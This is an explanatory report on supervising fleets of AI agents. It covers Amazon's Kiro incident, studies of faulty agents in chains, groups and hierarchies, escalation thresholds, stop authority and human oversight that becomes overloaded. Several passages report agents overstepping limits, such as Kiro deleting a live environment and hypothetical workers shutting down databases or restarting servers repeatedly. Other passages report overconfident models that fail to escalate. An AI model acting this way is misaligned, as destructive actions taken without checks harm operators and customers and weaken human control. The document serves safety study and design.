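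Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. The company said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It had also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than usual. Amazon rejected the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

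The two accounts differ on blame but largely agree on the mechanism. Kiro's role allowed it to delete a live environment without a second person's approval. The engineer who set Kiro to work also held that permission, so this was not a confused deputy problem. The failure was that the engineer's authority passed to Kiro without being narrowed.

A role that is too broad is a greater risk with an agent than with an ordinary script, even if the configuration error is identical, because an engineer can read a script's commands beforehand but not an agent's. Amazon is right, though, that a person with the same role could have typed the same command.

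Amazon's remedy was mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This brings back a second person, but a reviewer who approves access in advance still does not know what the agent will do with it. A check on the deletion itself would be stronger. In March 2026, replying to reports about outages on its shopping site, Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that AI had not caused it. Amazon said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

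### Which structure best withstands a faulty member

Permissions limit what a faulty agent can do itself, but they don't stop it from passing bad work to other agents. The way the fleet is organized may affect how that work spreads.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six multi-agent systems. Two were chains, in which each agent hands its work to the next; two were flat groups, in which the agents talk as equals; and two were hierarchies, in which a higher agent judges or combines the work of several others. The systems wrote programs, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences and rated texts. In one version of the test, a language model rewrote the faulty agent's role so that it would make subtle errors. In the other, a program corrupted some of the lines in each of the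 agent's messages, a fifth by default.

Average performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchies, 10.5% in the flat groups and 23.7% in the chains. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, but still ranks them first. The study tested only two systems of each type and used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the exact gaps probably mean little.

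Huang and colleagues' explanation matters more for a working fleet. In their hierarchies, several agents work on the same question, so the top agent sees a sound answer beside the faulty one. The shop's leads give each worker a different job, so a lead that receives a list of unused servers has no second list to compare it with. The shop would therefore gain little of this protection from its layers alone.

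A hierarchy is more vulnerable to a fault near the top than to one lower down. In one system, the programming score was 25.3 when the faulty agent assigned tasks and 29.3 when it carried them out. In another, the scores were 22.0 and 26.8. This fits the finding of Xie and colleagues that errors pass down from a hub far more easily than up from a worker. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management research, the zone of indifference, for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without question. Language models have a wide zone because they tend to comply with any request that breaks no explicit rule.

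In the weaker of two chains, giving subordinates the right to object recovered most of the programming score lost to a faulty agent. The faulty agent cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and instructing every agent to challenge the others' work brought it back to 70.7. Adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared structures without deliberately introducing faults. They ran 260 combinations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five structures, giving each structure the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. The five structures were the hub, the flat group, a single agent, independent agents whose answers a program simply joins together, and a hub whose workers also talk to one another.

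| Structure | Loss with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Average success (Kim and colleagues) | Error amplification (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | not tested | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | not tested | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Chain | 23.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Flat group | 10.5% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hub or hierarchy | 5.5% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hub whose workers also talk | not tested | 45.2% | 5.1 |

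The last column estimates, from the text the agents generate, how much extra work coordination failures cause, rather than counting errors. The hub's figure is a quarter of that for independent agents, but the effect on finished tasks is far smaller. Kim and colleagues estimate that multi-agent systems fail about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The average success rates in the table give ratios of 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for the hub and 0.98 for the flat group. On this evidence, some form of checking between agents is better than none, but it matters little whether a superior or a group of equals does it.

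The averages also combine very different results across tasks. The hub beat a single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, but did 50.3% worse on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. One reason is that coordination takes extra work. The hub averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 debates between open-weight models on questions in fields such as medicine, finance and programming. They used language models to classify the 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round, and the classifications agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 200 debates. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates and faulty group decisions in 83.4%. Failures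 of the moderator or the hierarchy were one of the large categories that the researchers had to subdivide.

Pitre and colleagues also compared groups that answered the same questions and differed in one feature. A hierarchy made answers swing back and forth less often but did not reduce failures. Assigning roles had no detectable effect, and going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that combine several facts. A group with a steady leader but no access to evidence may settle on its wrong answer sooner.

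The case against relying on a hub is strongest in Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*. They traced failures in four kinds of fleet, which did research, programming, web browsing and document search, and attributed only 32.4% to the workers. The orchestrator caused most of the rest. They describe its difficulty with a formula for *H*, its uncertainty in bits about which worker to call at time *t*:

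*H*(*t*) = *A* e^(−*γt*) sin(*ωt* + *φ*) + *β* ln(*t* + 1) + *H*₀

With seven workers, *H* is 0 when the orchestrator is certain and about 2.8 when all seven look equally suitable. The first term oscillates and fades as the task becomes clearer, at a speed set by *γ*. The second term grows as reports accumulate in the orchestrator's context, and *β* measures how badly the model copes with them. *H*₀ is the uncertainty that remains whatever the task. If *β* is positive, the orchestrator eventually becomes less sure which worker to call in a long job. The formula fits the recorded runs, which lasted at most 20 steps, but Zhu and colleagues derive it from an analogy with physics, which does not prove the cause.

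Kim and colleagues found contrary evidence on web research, where fleets with strong workers under a weaker orchestrator beat fleets with weaker workers under a strong orchestrator in all three model families. However, they tested a single set of tasks, and a weaker orchestrator is not the same fault as one that hands out wrong tasks. Both findings could hold if a weaker model can split up a simple search but loses track of a long job.

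The studies still disagree mostly because they varied different things. Huang and colleagues put one bad agent into a sound team, where a superior who compares answers can overrule it. In the other studies the agents made their own mistakes, and several could be wrong together, leaving the superior no reliable answer to choose. For the shop, this means a lead protects against a faulty worker if it has a second source to check the work against. Otherwise the extra layer mainly adds turns and another agent whose errors reach everyone below it.

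### Central control, local control and the Incident Command System

The question of who should command is older than AI agents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted industrial systems by two properties. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly, with no slack for a pause. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see.

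Tight coupling requires central control, because people must respond at once and in an agreed way. Complexity requires local control, because only those close to the trouble can investigate it, and they need the freedom to act on what they find. Central control suits a dam, which is tightly coupled but simple, and local control suits a university, which is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and complex, so it needs both kinds of control. Perrow concluded that no organisation can be fully central and fully local at the same time, and that serious accidents in such plants are therefore to be expected.

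The shop has both properties. Its agents act on status board entries within moments, which leaves no slack. Its billing workers brought down the last database servers by restarting payment servers, an interaction no one had designed. By Perrow's reasoning, the shop needs an orchestrator that can halt everything at once and workers that can investigate on their own.

One practical model for dividing authority is the Incident Command System, which US fire services developed after agencies struggled to work together during the 1970 California wildfires. One commander is responsible for the whole incident. Everyone else reports to exactly one supervisor, and each supervisor directs three to seven people, usually about five. The commander sets the objectives, and crews choose their tactics within them. The commander adds layers of supervision as an incident grows and removes them as it shrinks.

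This arrangement eases Perrow's dilemma by dividing decisions between the levels. It works less well where the parts depend so closely on one another that a local tactic changes the whole situation. It also assumes that supervisors share training and understand a short order the same way. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, who studied its use by US search and rescue teams, argued in 2006 that it works best among responders who already form a community and face familiar demands.

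Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in 1987 that on aircraft carriers even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck was allowed and required to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Only superiors could restart them. The shop could likewise let any agent block a shutdown but only the orchestrator approve one. A faulty worker might then block harmless shutdowns, but that would harm the shop much less than losing its databases.

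Human attention limits how many people one supervisor can direct, but the right number for agents is uncertain. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens (the units of text that models process) agents used to build applications. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose beyond that. Kim and colleagues put the limit at three or four agents if the total budget stays fixed. Tomašev and colleagues expect the best number to vary with the task, the agents' reliability and how serious an error would be.

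Much larger fleets can work. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. In another project, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Both jobs could be split into parts, such as drivers and an installer for the operating system and separate lemmas for the proof. The proof checker also rejects any faulty step, so the agents above don't have to catch it. These demonstrations don't show how often such fleets fail.

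A human-sized limit on how many agents each supervisor directs would add layers to a fleet that large, and findings are lost at each layer. If each supervisor directs five agents, a fleet of 1,000 needs five layers below the orchestrator. At the loss per layer that Rong He estimated, which is probably too high, 4% of the findings at the bottom would reach the top. If each supervisor directs 32 agents, two layers are enough and 29% would reach the top by the same estimate, but each supervisor has less attention for each agent.

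### Who can order a stop

All these structures depend on someone at the top being able to command every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance by the extent to which this is true, and the power to order a stop depends on the level.

| Level | Who sets the rules | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation, for any agent |
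| Federated | Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and for others' agents only whoever the rules empower |
| Open | No central authority | Each organisation for its own agents only |

Suppose the shop joins a marketplace in which a payment company's agent handles refunds. If that agent starts refunding the same orders repeatedly, the people on call can stop the shop's billing workers and withdraw any access the shop has granted, but they cannot stop the agent itself. They have to reach the payment company, or the marketplace's operator if the marketplace agreement lets the operator suspend members. If the agreement doesn't say who can stop the agent, the refunds continue while the companies work out who is responsible. In a similar case, where several agencies have legal authority, the Incident Command System has their commanders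 work as one group and set a single list of objectives.

Chains of contracts make this harder. If the payment company's agent passes the work to a third company's agent, the shop has no contract with the third company and may not know that it exists. Tomašev and colleagues propose making each company responsible for the agents it hires. They also call for protocols that withdraw a malicious agent's credentials down the chain.

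On the open internet, the shop's agents may deal with agents whose owners nobody can identify. The shop can block such an agent, but it cannot order it to stop. Reid and colleagues consider tightly restricting what an organisation's own agents may do there. Permissions that expire also help. If the shop gives an outside agent access for ten minutes at a time, the access ends when the shop stops renewing it, even if the other side never answers.

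## When an agent should hand a decision upward

Permissions determine what an agent can do, but within those limits the agent still has to decide when to ask first. If the shop's database worker had asked before it marked four servers as unused, someone might have checked their live connections. But if all nine workers asked before every entry, the leads would do little except answer questions. A rule for escalation has to weigh the time spent asking against the harm a wrong decision could do.

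### The break-even point

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the simplest rule of this kind. An agent has reached a decision that is right with probability *p*. Asking costs *c*, the time and effort of whoever answers. A wrong action costs *w*, and a right one costs nothing. Acting therefore costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average, and asking is cheaper when *c* < (1 − *p*)*w*, which is the same as

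*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

Suppose a question costs the shop 50 and a wrong shutdown costs 200. The worker should act without asking if its chance of being right is above 1 − 50/200, or 75%. At 80% it should go ahead, because acting costs 40 on average and asking costs 50. At 70% it should ask, because acting would cost 60 on average.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost if the agent estimates *p* correctly. If the estimate is always ten points too high, the agent in effect uses a threshold of 65%. It then goes ahead in cases where acting has an expected cost of up to 70 and asking would have cost 50.

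Their model has one agent and one person, but it can be extended to a fleet as an illustration. If four other agents read the worker's entry and repeat its error, the five errors cost 200 each, or 1,000 in total, and the threshold rises to 95%. If each of the four repeats it only half the time, the expected cost is 600 and the threshold is about 92%. A worker that is 85% sure may therefore be right to act on a belief itself but wrong to post it on the status board without asking. For an error that costs 100,000, such as deleting the customer records, the threshold is 99.95%. No agent can estimate its own reliability that precisely, so a fixed rule that it must always ask makes more sense there.

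The rule also assumes that the helper who answers is always right. If the helper is right with probability *q*, asking costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*w*, and the threshold drops to *q* − *c*/*w*. With a helper who is right 90% of the time, the shop's threshold drops from 75% to 65%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the best rule therefore does not always hand over the decisions the agent is least certain about, since the helper may do no better on them. For example, a database lead that reads the same status board as its workers may be no better than they are at judging whether server 12 is idle. The cost of asking also rises when the people who answer already have a queue.

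### How cautious models are by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, two from each of four families, on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would judge a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each model made a prediction, saw it again, and chose between acting on it and escalating to a person. Each case came with a hint about how predictable it was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. By comparing cases with stronger and weaker hints, the researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

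The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini, which would act when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more often than not even when it was certain to be right. Size did not predict caution. GPT-5-nano is smaller than GPT-5-mini but had a higher threshold, at 91%, while the larger of the Qwen models had the higher threshold, at 81% against 56%. None of these thresholds is wrong, because nobody had told the models how serious an error would be. But a company that swaps one model for another may unintentionally change how often its agents escalate.

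The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate without the hint. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one with Wikipedia comments. The method is indirect because it assumes that a model escalates for the same reasons with and without a hint, and some models' escalation rates moved up and down as the hints grew stronger. Individual estimates are therefore rough, but the general pattern of overconfidence is probably real for these models.

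DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two models to a chosen threshold. They tried telling the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, letting them reason for longer, and doing both. That ratio makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the 75% threshold.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
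| Hint and cost information | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost information and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone did not help Qwen, because it improved the model's predictions but also made it less likely to escalate. Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above one. Almost every decision then matched this rule, even on the film task, which they had kept out of the training.

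The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the hint gives the model an accuracy, the number it is worst at estimating. Without the hint, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking. The model did the arithmetic correctly but with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, because training had taught it to use a probability but not to estimate one.

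A fleet could supply that number from outside. For example, the shop's harness could record how often past lists of idle servers were right and show the worker that share each time. But the study provides little evidence about harder settings, because its tasks had only two possible answers and fixed costs, and most of its models are small by current standards.

### Asking partway through a task

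An agent that works for an hour can ask for help at many points. If it waits until the end, it has already spent the effort and may have done damage. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Nadeem Shaikh, 2026) treats the timing as an optimal-stopping problem, in which collecting each new piece of evidence uses resources and the decision-maker must choose when to stop. In the paper, a small, cheap model works through a task and can hand it to a stronger model at any step.

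After each step, the system updates *b*, the probability that the small model's finished answer will be right, using a signal from the model such as how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the possible next words. Suppose the model solves 60% of such tasks, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the latest signal is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1 and *b* drops to 43%. The system has to learn how signals relate to success from past runs with known results, because a model can be fluent and wrong.

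With the letters used above, and *k* for the cost of one more step, handing over now costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*w*. Finishing the task costs *k* for every remaining step plus (1 − *b*)*w*. The small model should therefore hand over when

*b* < *q* − *c*/*w* + (remaining steps × *k*)/*w*

The first two terms together give the threshold for a fallible helper. The last term raises the threshold early in a task, when handing over saves the most work.

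This formula compares handing over now only with never handing over, so an agent that follows it hands over too soon. In Shaikh's simulation a task had 40 steps, *q* was 0.9, *c* was 0.15, *w* was 1 and *k* was 0.002, which puts the first threshold at 0.828. The small model was right 60% of the time, so under this rule it handed over 62% of tasks after one step. But one more step adds a penalty of only 0.002 and may show that the work is going well.

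The full solution works backwards from the last step, accounting for what the agent could learn at each step. Its threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for nearly the whole task and jumps to 0.75 at the end. With this solution, the small model handed over 40% of tasks, compared with 68% under the simple formula, and the system got 96.0% right instead of 93.4%, at a lower cost. Shaikh generated the signals to fit the theory, so these results check the mathematics but do not show how well the method works with real models.

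Waiting carries little risk in that simulation because a wrong step harms nobody until the final answer. Waiting one more step is far riskier when the worker's next step is a shutdown. It then matters that the warning comes while recovery is still possible, a property that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls earliness.

Shaikh also ran a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3% of them, and the larger one, with 7 billion, solved 80.9%. To solve about 75% of the tasks, handing over partway used 30.2% fewer generated tokens than letting the small model finish and then passing on its least certain answers. This method handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. The saving in money is probably smaller, because the count weighs tokens from both models equally.

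Early escalation has two further limits. Given one task that would succeed and one that would fail, the estimate ranked them correctly 51% of the time at the start, barely above chance, and 76% by the end. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, so no rule for handing tasks over to it would have made those succeed.

Confident errors do the most harm. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model asked for help on 37% of tasks instead of 47%. Shaikh proves that, at the break-even threshold, the extra cost of a bad estimate is at most *w* times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. Improving the estimates therefore helps more than refining the rule. No version of the rule would have helped the shop's first worker, because the monitoring tool's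 list gave it no reason for doubt.

### Asking the sender

When an agent lacks a fact that the agent before it has, asking that agent a short question may be enough, without passing the decision up. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between two agents and decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask and how to word it.

Specialists labeled what went wrong in the messages in 824 logs of agents working together. In 36.8% of cases the sender passed on a wrong intermediate result, in 29.1% it left out something the next agent needed, and in 27.3% the two agents used the same word or variable for different things. In the remaining 6.8%, the task had gone to an agent not suited to it.

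AgentAsk learned first from questions that a stronger model had asked, and then by trial and error. It was rewarded when one question settled the matter and penalized when it had to ask again or asked too often. Lin and colleagues added it to four existing multi-agent systems, otherwise unchanged, and tested these on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average scores rose by 3.29 to 3.45 points, or by 4.40 to 4.69 points when GPT-5 asked the questions instead. The 4.69 figure in the paper's abstract therefore comes from the tests with GPT-5. In one comparison on school mathematics, AgentAsk added 8% to the running time and 4.9% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% and 34%.

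A single question settled 82.5% of the cases with missing information, 75.4% of those with a wrong result, 58.3% of those with mixed-up references and 49.5% of those where the agent was unsuited to the task. A case counted as settled if AgentAsk judged that no further question was needed, even if the answer had not been shown to be true. This matters most for wrong results. If the shop's cost-cutting worker had asked the first worker whether the four servers were really unused, the first worker would have looked at its list and said yes. Asking where the list came from would be more useful, because the answer points to a source that someone can check.

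Agents should also limit the questions they ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a rule under which an agent asks only if its most informative possible question is worth more than the interruption.

### Counting failures

All these rules depend on an estimate of how likely an agent is to be right. An older method doesn't need one. Erlang is a programming language designed for telephone systems, and programs written with OTP, its standard libraries, arrange their processes in a supervision tree. Erlang's official guide, *Supervisor Behaviour*, describes a supervisor as a process that starts other processes, watches them and restarts any that stop. A supervisor may have its own supervisor, which gives layers much like the shop's.

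The programmer can set a supervisor to restart only the process that failed, all the processes it supervises, or the failed process and those that started after it. The last option suits a chain in which later processes rely on earlier ones.

The programmer also sets how many restarts the supervisor may make within a given time. If it would exceed that limit, it stops all its processes and then itself. The supervisor above then either restarts it or stops as well. A failure that restarting does not fix therefore moves up the tree without any process having to recognise that it needs help.

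Suppose the shop's harness runs such a supervisor over the three database workers, with a limit of three restarts in 60 seconds. One worker crashes at 0, 15 and 30 seconds, and the supervisor restarts it each time. When the worker crashes again at 45 seconds, a fourth restart would break the limit, so the supervisor shuts down all three workers, including the two healthy ones, and then itself. If the fourth crash had come at 70 seconds, the first restart would have been more than 60 seconds old, and the supervisor would have restarted the worker.

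Restart limits multiply from layer to layer. If two supervisors, one above the other, each allow ten restarts, a process at the bottom can restart 100 times before the top one gives up. Erlang's guide suggests a smaller number at the top, such as three. A limit of three restarts per minute also lets a process crash about every 20 seconds, or 180 times an hour, all night without the supervisor escalating. That may be tolerable for an ordinary process, but an agent has to read its instructions and pay for its tokens again after every restart. A longer period catches slow failures, but if it is too long, the supervisor counts unrelated crashes together.

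When a supervisor restarts, it brings back only the processes on its written list and loses any that were added while it was running. This matters for fleets whose leads create workers as they go.

Counting works only for faults that stop a process, because a supervisor detects no others. The worker with the wrong list never crashed, and restarting it with the same list would have repeated the error.

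### When no answer comes

An agent that escalates may get no reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe met this problem in Electric Elves, a system they ran at the University of Southern California in 2000 (*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2011). About ten researchers each had a software agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its owner to give talks. Friday often could not determine whether its owner would make it to a meeting on time, so it had to either ask its owner or decide itself.

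The first version of Friday asked and then waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because each postponement looked reasonable in isolation.

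Scerri and colleagues replaced both rules with what they call transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a planned sequence of handovers, written as a string of letters. *H*(5)*A* means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. *D* stands for a change of plan that allows more time, such as telling everyone that the meeting will start 15 minutes late. *HDA* means that the agent asks the human, postpones if no answer comes, and decides alone only if the extra time also passes without a reply.

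To compare strategies, the agent needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how soon the person is likely to answer, how much waiting would harm everyone else, and how much harm a postponement would do. Scerri and colleagues used rough values for these and calculated the value of each strategy. A person at a desk took five minutes to answer on average, and one with a handheld device took an hour.

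| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, owner in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, owner out of the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, owner out of the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses are enormous because the penalty for keeping people waiting is assumed to grow exponentially, so they shouldn't be taken literally. The ranking of the strategies is more informative. Waiting indefinitely is the worst choice in every row, and postponing helps only when a little more time is likely to bring an answer. The agent gains nothing from the delay if the person probably won't answer or would have answered at once.

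In general, an agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of the person's better judgement. If each minute of waiting does the same harm, and the person is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, this balance doesn't change with time, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit makes sense when each further minute does more harm than the last or an answer becomes less likely.

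Friday's owners could also set limits. Some forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime, and some required it to ask them in certain situations, even when it calculated that another action was better. The system itself never postponed a meeting more than three times.

The new version monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and repeated none of the early blunders. For most people, Friday postponed at least half of the delayed meetings by itself. The evidence is limited because the system's builders were among its users, there was no comparison group, and the stakes were low. The system also assumed that a person who answered was always right.

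In the shop, the same reasoning produces different safe defaults, the actions an agent takes on its own when it cannot get an answer, so a single time limit would not suit every question. Suppose a worker asks at three in the morning whether to shut down an apparently idle server, and nobody replies. Leaving the server on uses a little electricity at a constant rate, so the worker should leave it on and keep waiting. Now suppose a disk is filling up and the checkout will fail when it is full. Waiting becomes much more harmful at that point, so the worker should first delay it with a step that it can undo, such as pausing the nightly reports that write to the disk. If there is still no answer shortly before the disk fills, the worker should act within its permissions.

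### Agents as first responders

Software companies keep engineers on call, and alarms can page them at any hour. Boris Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should take the first call. Companies set their alarms to go off rarely, he writes, because every alarm uses up a person's attention. Agents could run thousands of checks, follow up small irregularities that nobody would wake an engineer for, and repair what they can. They would page a person only for a novel problem, with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a company on this idea.

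A day later, Lorin Hochstein replied in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) that agents on call are a form of control automation, and that complex automation has failures of its own. His examples are the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He accepts that agents will fix many faults, but he fears the rare one that they cannot fix and try to fix anyway. Their attempts make it worse, and people come in late and have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and the agents' behaviour all at once. They may also have to fight agents that are still attempting repairs. The billing workers' restarts in the shop were a small version of this.

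Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will notice that a problem is beyond it before it acts, as Tane's plan requires. The evidence on thresholds supports Hochstein. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were overconfident in two thirds of conditions, and in Shaikh's simulation the most misleading cases led to fewer requests for help. But those were small models on narrow tasks, and a strong current model with access to a company's logs may judge better.

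Tane suggests a test for sceptics. A team gives an agent read-only access and the team's noisiest alarm, and lets the agent post an explanation before any engineer looks. Over two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers find something the agent missed. This would show how the agent handles common alarms, but Hochstein's incident is rare by definition and would almost certainly not occur in those two weeks.

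For several months, Anthropic has used its Claude model as first responder to failures in its system for building and testing software, according to *Claude on call*. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It decides whether to page someone partly by written rules. For example, it should page if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known release. Staff can also report a problem or open an incident themselves, so a missed alarm does not leave people uninformed. Claude most often repairs a failure by proposing a code change, which the engineer on call reviews and merges.

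The account promotes a product and gives no figures for missed pages or wrong diagnoses, although it states that Claude is not always right the first time. The arrangement it describes is more cautious than letting agents repair systems alone. Tane allows for both proposed changes and automatic repairs, and Hochstein's scenario requires agents with permission to act without a person. The one exception at Anthropic is a separate agent that raises and lowers the share of traffic that new features receive, using an engineer's own permissions, as Kiro did at Amazon.

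Even if agents page people at the right moment, those people may be less able to help. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, applies a 40-year-old idea about automation to AI. The more a system handles by itself, the more the remaining cases depend on the human operator, and the less practice that operator has had. Reed adds that heavy reliance on AI can double recovery time.

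For the shop, a sensible compromise would limit attempts as a supervision tree limits restarts. Billing workers could restart a payment server twice, and a third failure would page a person however sure the workers were of their diagnosis. They would then have to stop restarting servers until that person replied, unless waiting was clearly more dangerous. Hochstein's earlier post, *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), points out that responders have to work to keep a common picture of the current harm, the theories about its cause and the repairs under way. A person who has just been paged starts without that picture, so the page should list what the agents have already changed.

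## What happens when many agents escalate at once

The three people on call in the shop can answer only so many questions, so when one fault makes many agents ask at the same time, each question delays the ones behind it. The rule for a single escalation misses this because it treats the downside of asking as fixed. Reid and colleagues count human oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of multi-agent systems. Arithmetic and a well-documented evening in San Francisco both show how this happens.

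### A one-hour fault and a five-hour queue

Suppose each of the three people clears 20 requests an hour, or 60 in total. On an ordinary day the agents send 30 an hour, so the people are busy half the time. Then a monitoring tool fails, the workers can no longer tell which servers are in use, and requests rise to 180 an hour for one hour.

The team clears 60 of the 180 requests that arrive during the hour of the fault, leaving 120. If people answer in order of arrival, the last request of that hour waits two hours, because the team clears 60 an hour. Demand then falls back to 30 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by 30 an hour and takes four more hours to clear. In total, the one-hour fault slows decisions for five hours.

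In general, if a team can clear *m* requests an hour and a surge of *s* requests an hour lasts *T* hours, the backlog is (*s* − *m*)*T* requests and the longest wait is the backlog divided by *m*. Once demand returns to its ordinary level of *d* requests an hour, the time to clear the backlog is the backlog divided by *m* − *d*. This time grows quickly when ordinary demand is close to the team's capacity. With an ordinary demand of 50 requests an hour instead of 30, the same 120 requests would take 12 hours to clear.

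Operators can't predict a surge of escalations from records of ordinary days. If requests arrived independently at an average of 30 an hour, more than 60 would arrive in a single hour only about once in 250 years, so three people would seem to be enough.

The wait also makes some answers useless. A disk may have filled up before anyone reads the question about it, and a server that was idle when the worker asked may be busy two hours later. An agent that gets no reply may resend its question, and someone then has to read the duplicate.

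### How many machines one person can attend to

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich gave it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

*FO* = (*NT* + *IE*) / *IE*

Neglect tolerance (*NT*) is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction effort (*IE*) is how long a person needs to attend to it once. In the shop, a request takes three minutes. If a worker runs for 57 minutes between requests, one person can look after 20 workers (60/3). If a shared fault cuts the 57 minutes to seven, the same person can look after three.

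The formula assumes that requests for help are independent and do not overlap, so the other machines keep running while the person helps one. If 20 workers ask at once, the last waits 57 minutes before anyone looks at its request. The formula is optimistic even for independent machines. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), added waiting times to a simulation of independent drones, and the predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of which drone needed them.

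Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives one of the few published staffing figures for robotaxis. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants answer questions from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car's software can reject their advice. If each answer took one minute, one assistant could handle 43 cars as long as each car ran for 42 minutes between questions. If each car ran for only five minutes between questions, one assistant could handle six.

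A staffing ratio therefore means little without the rate of requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

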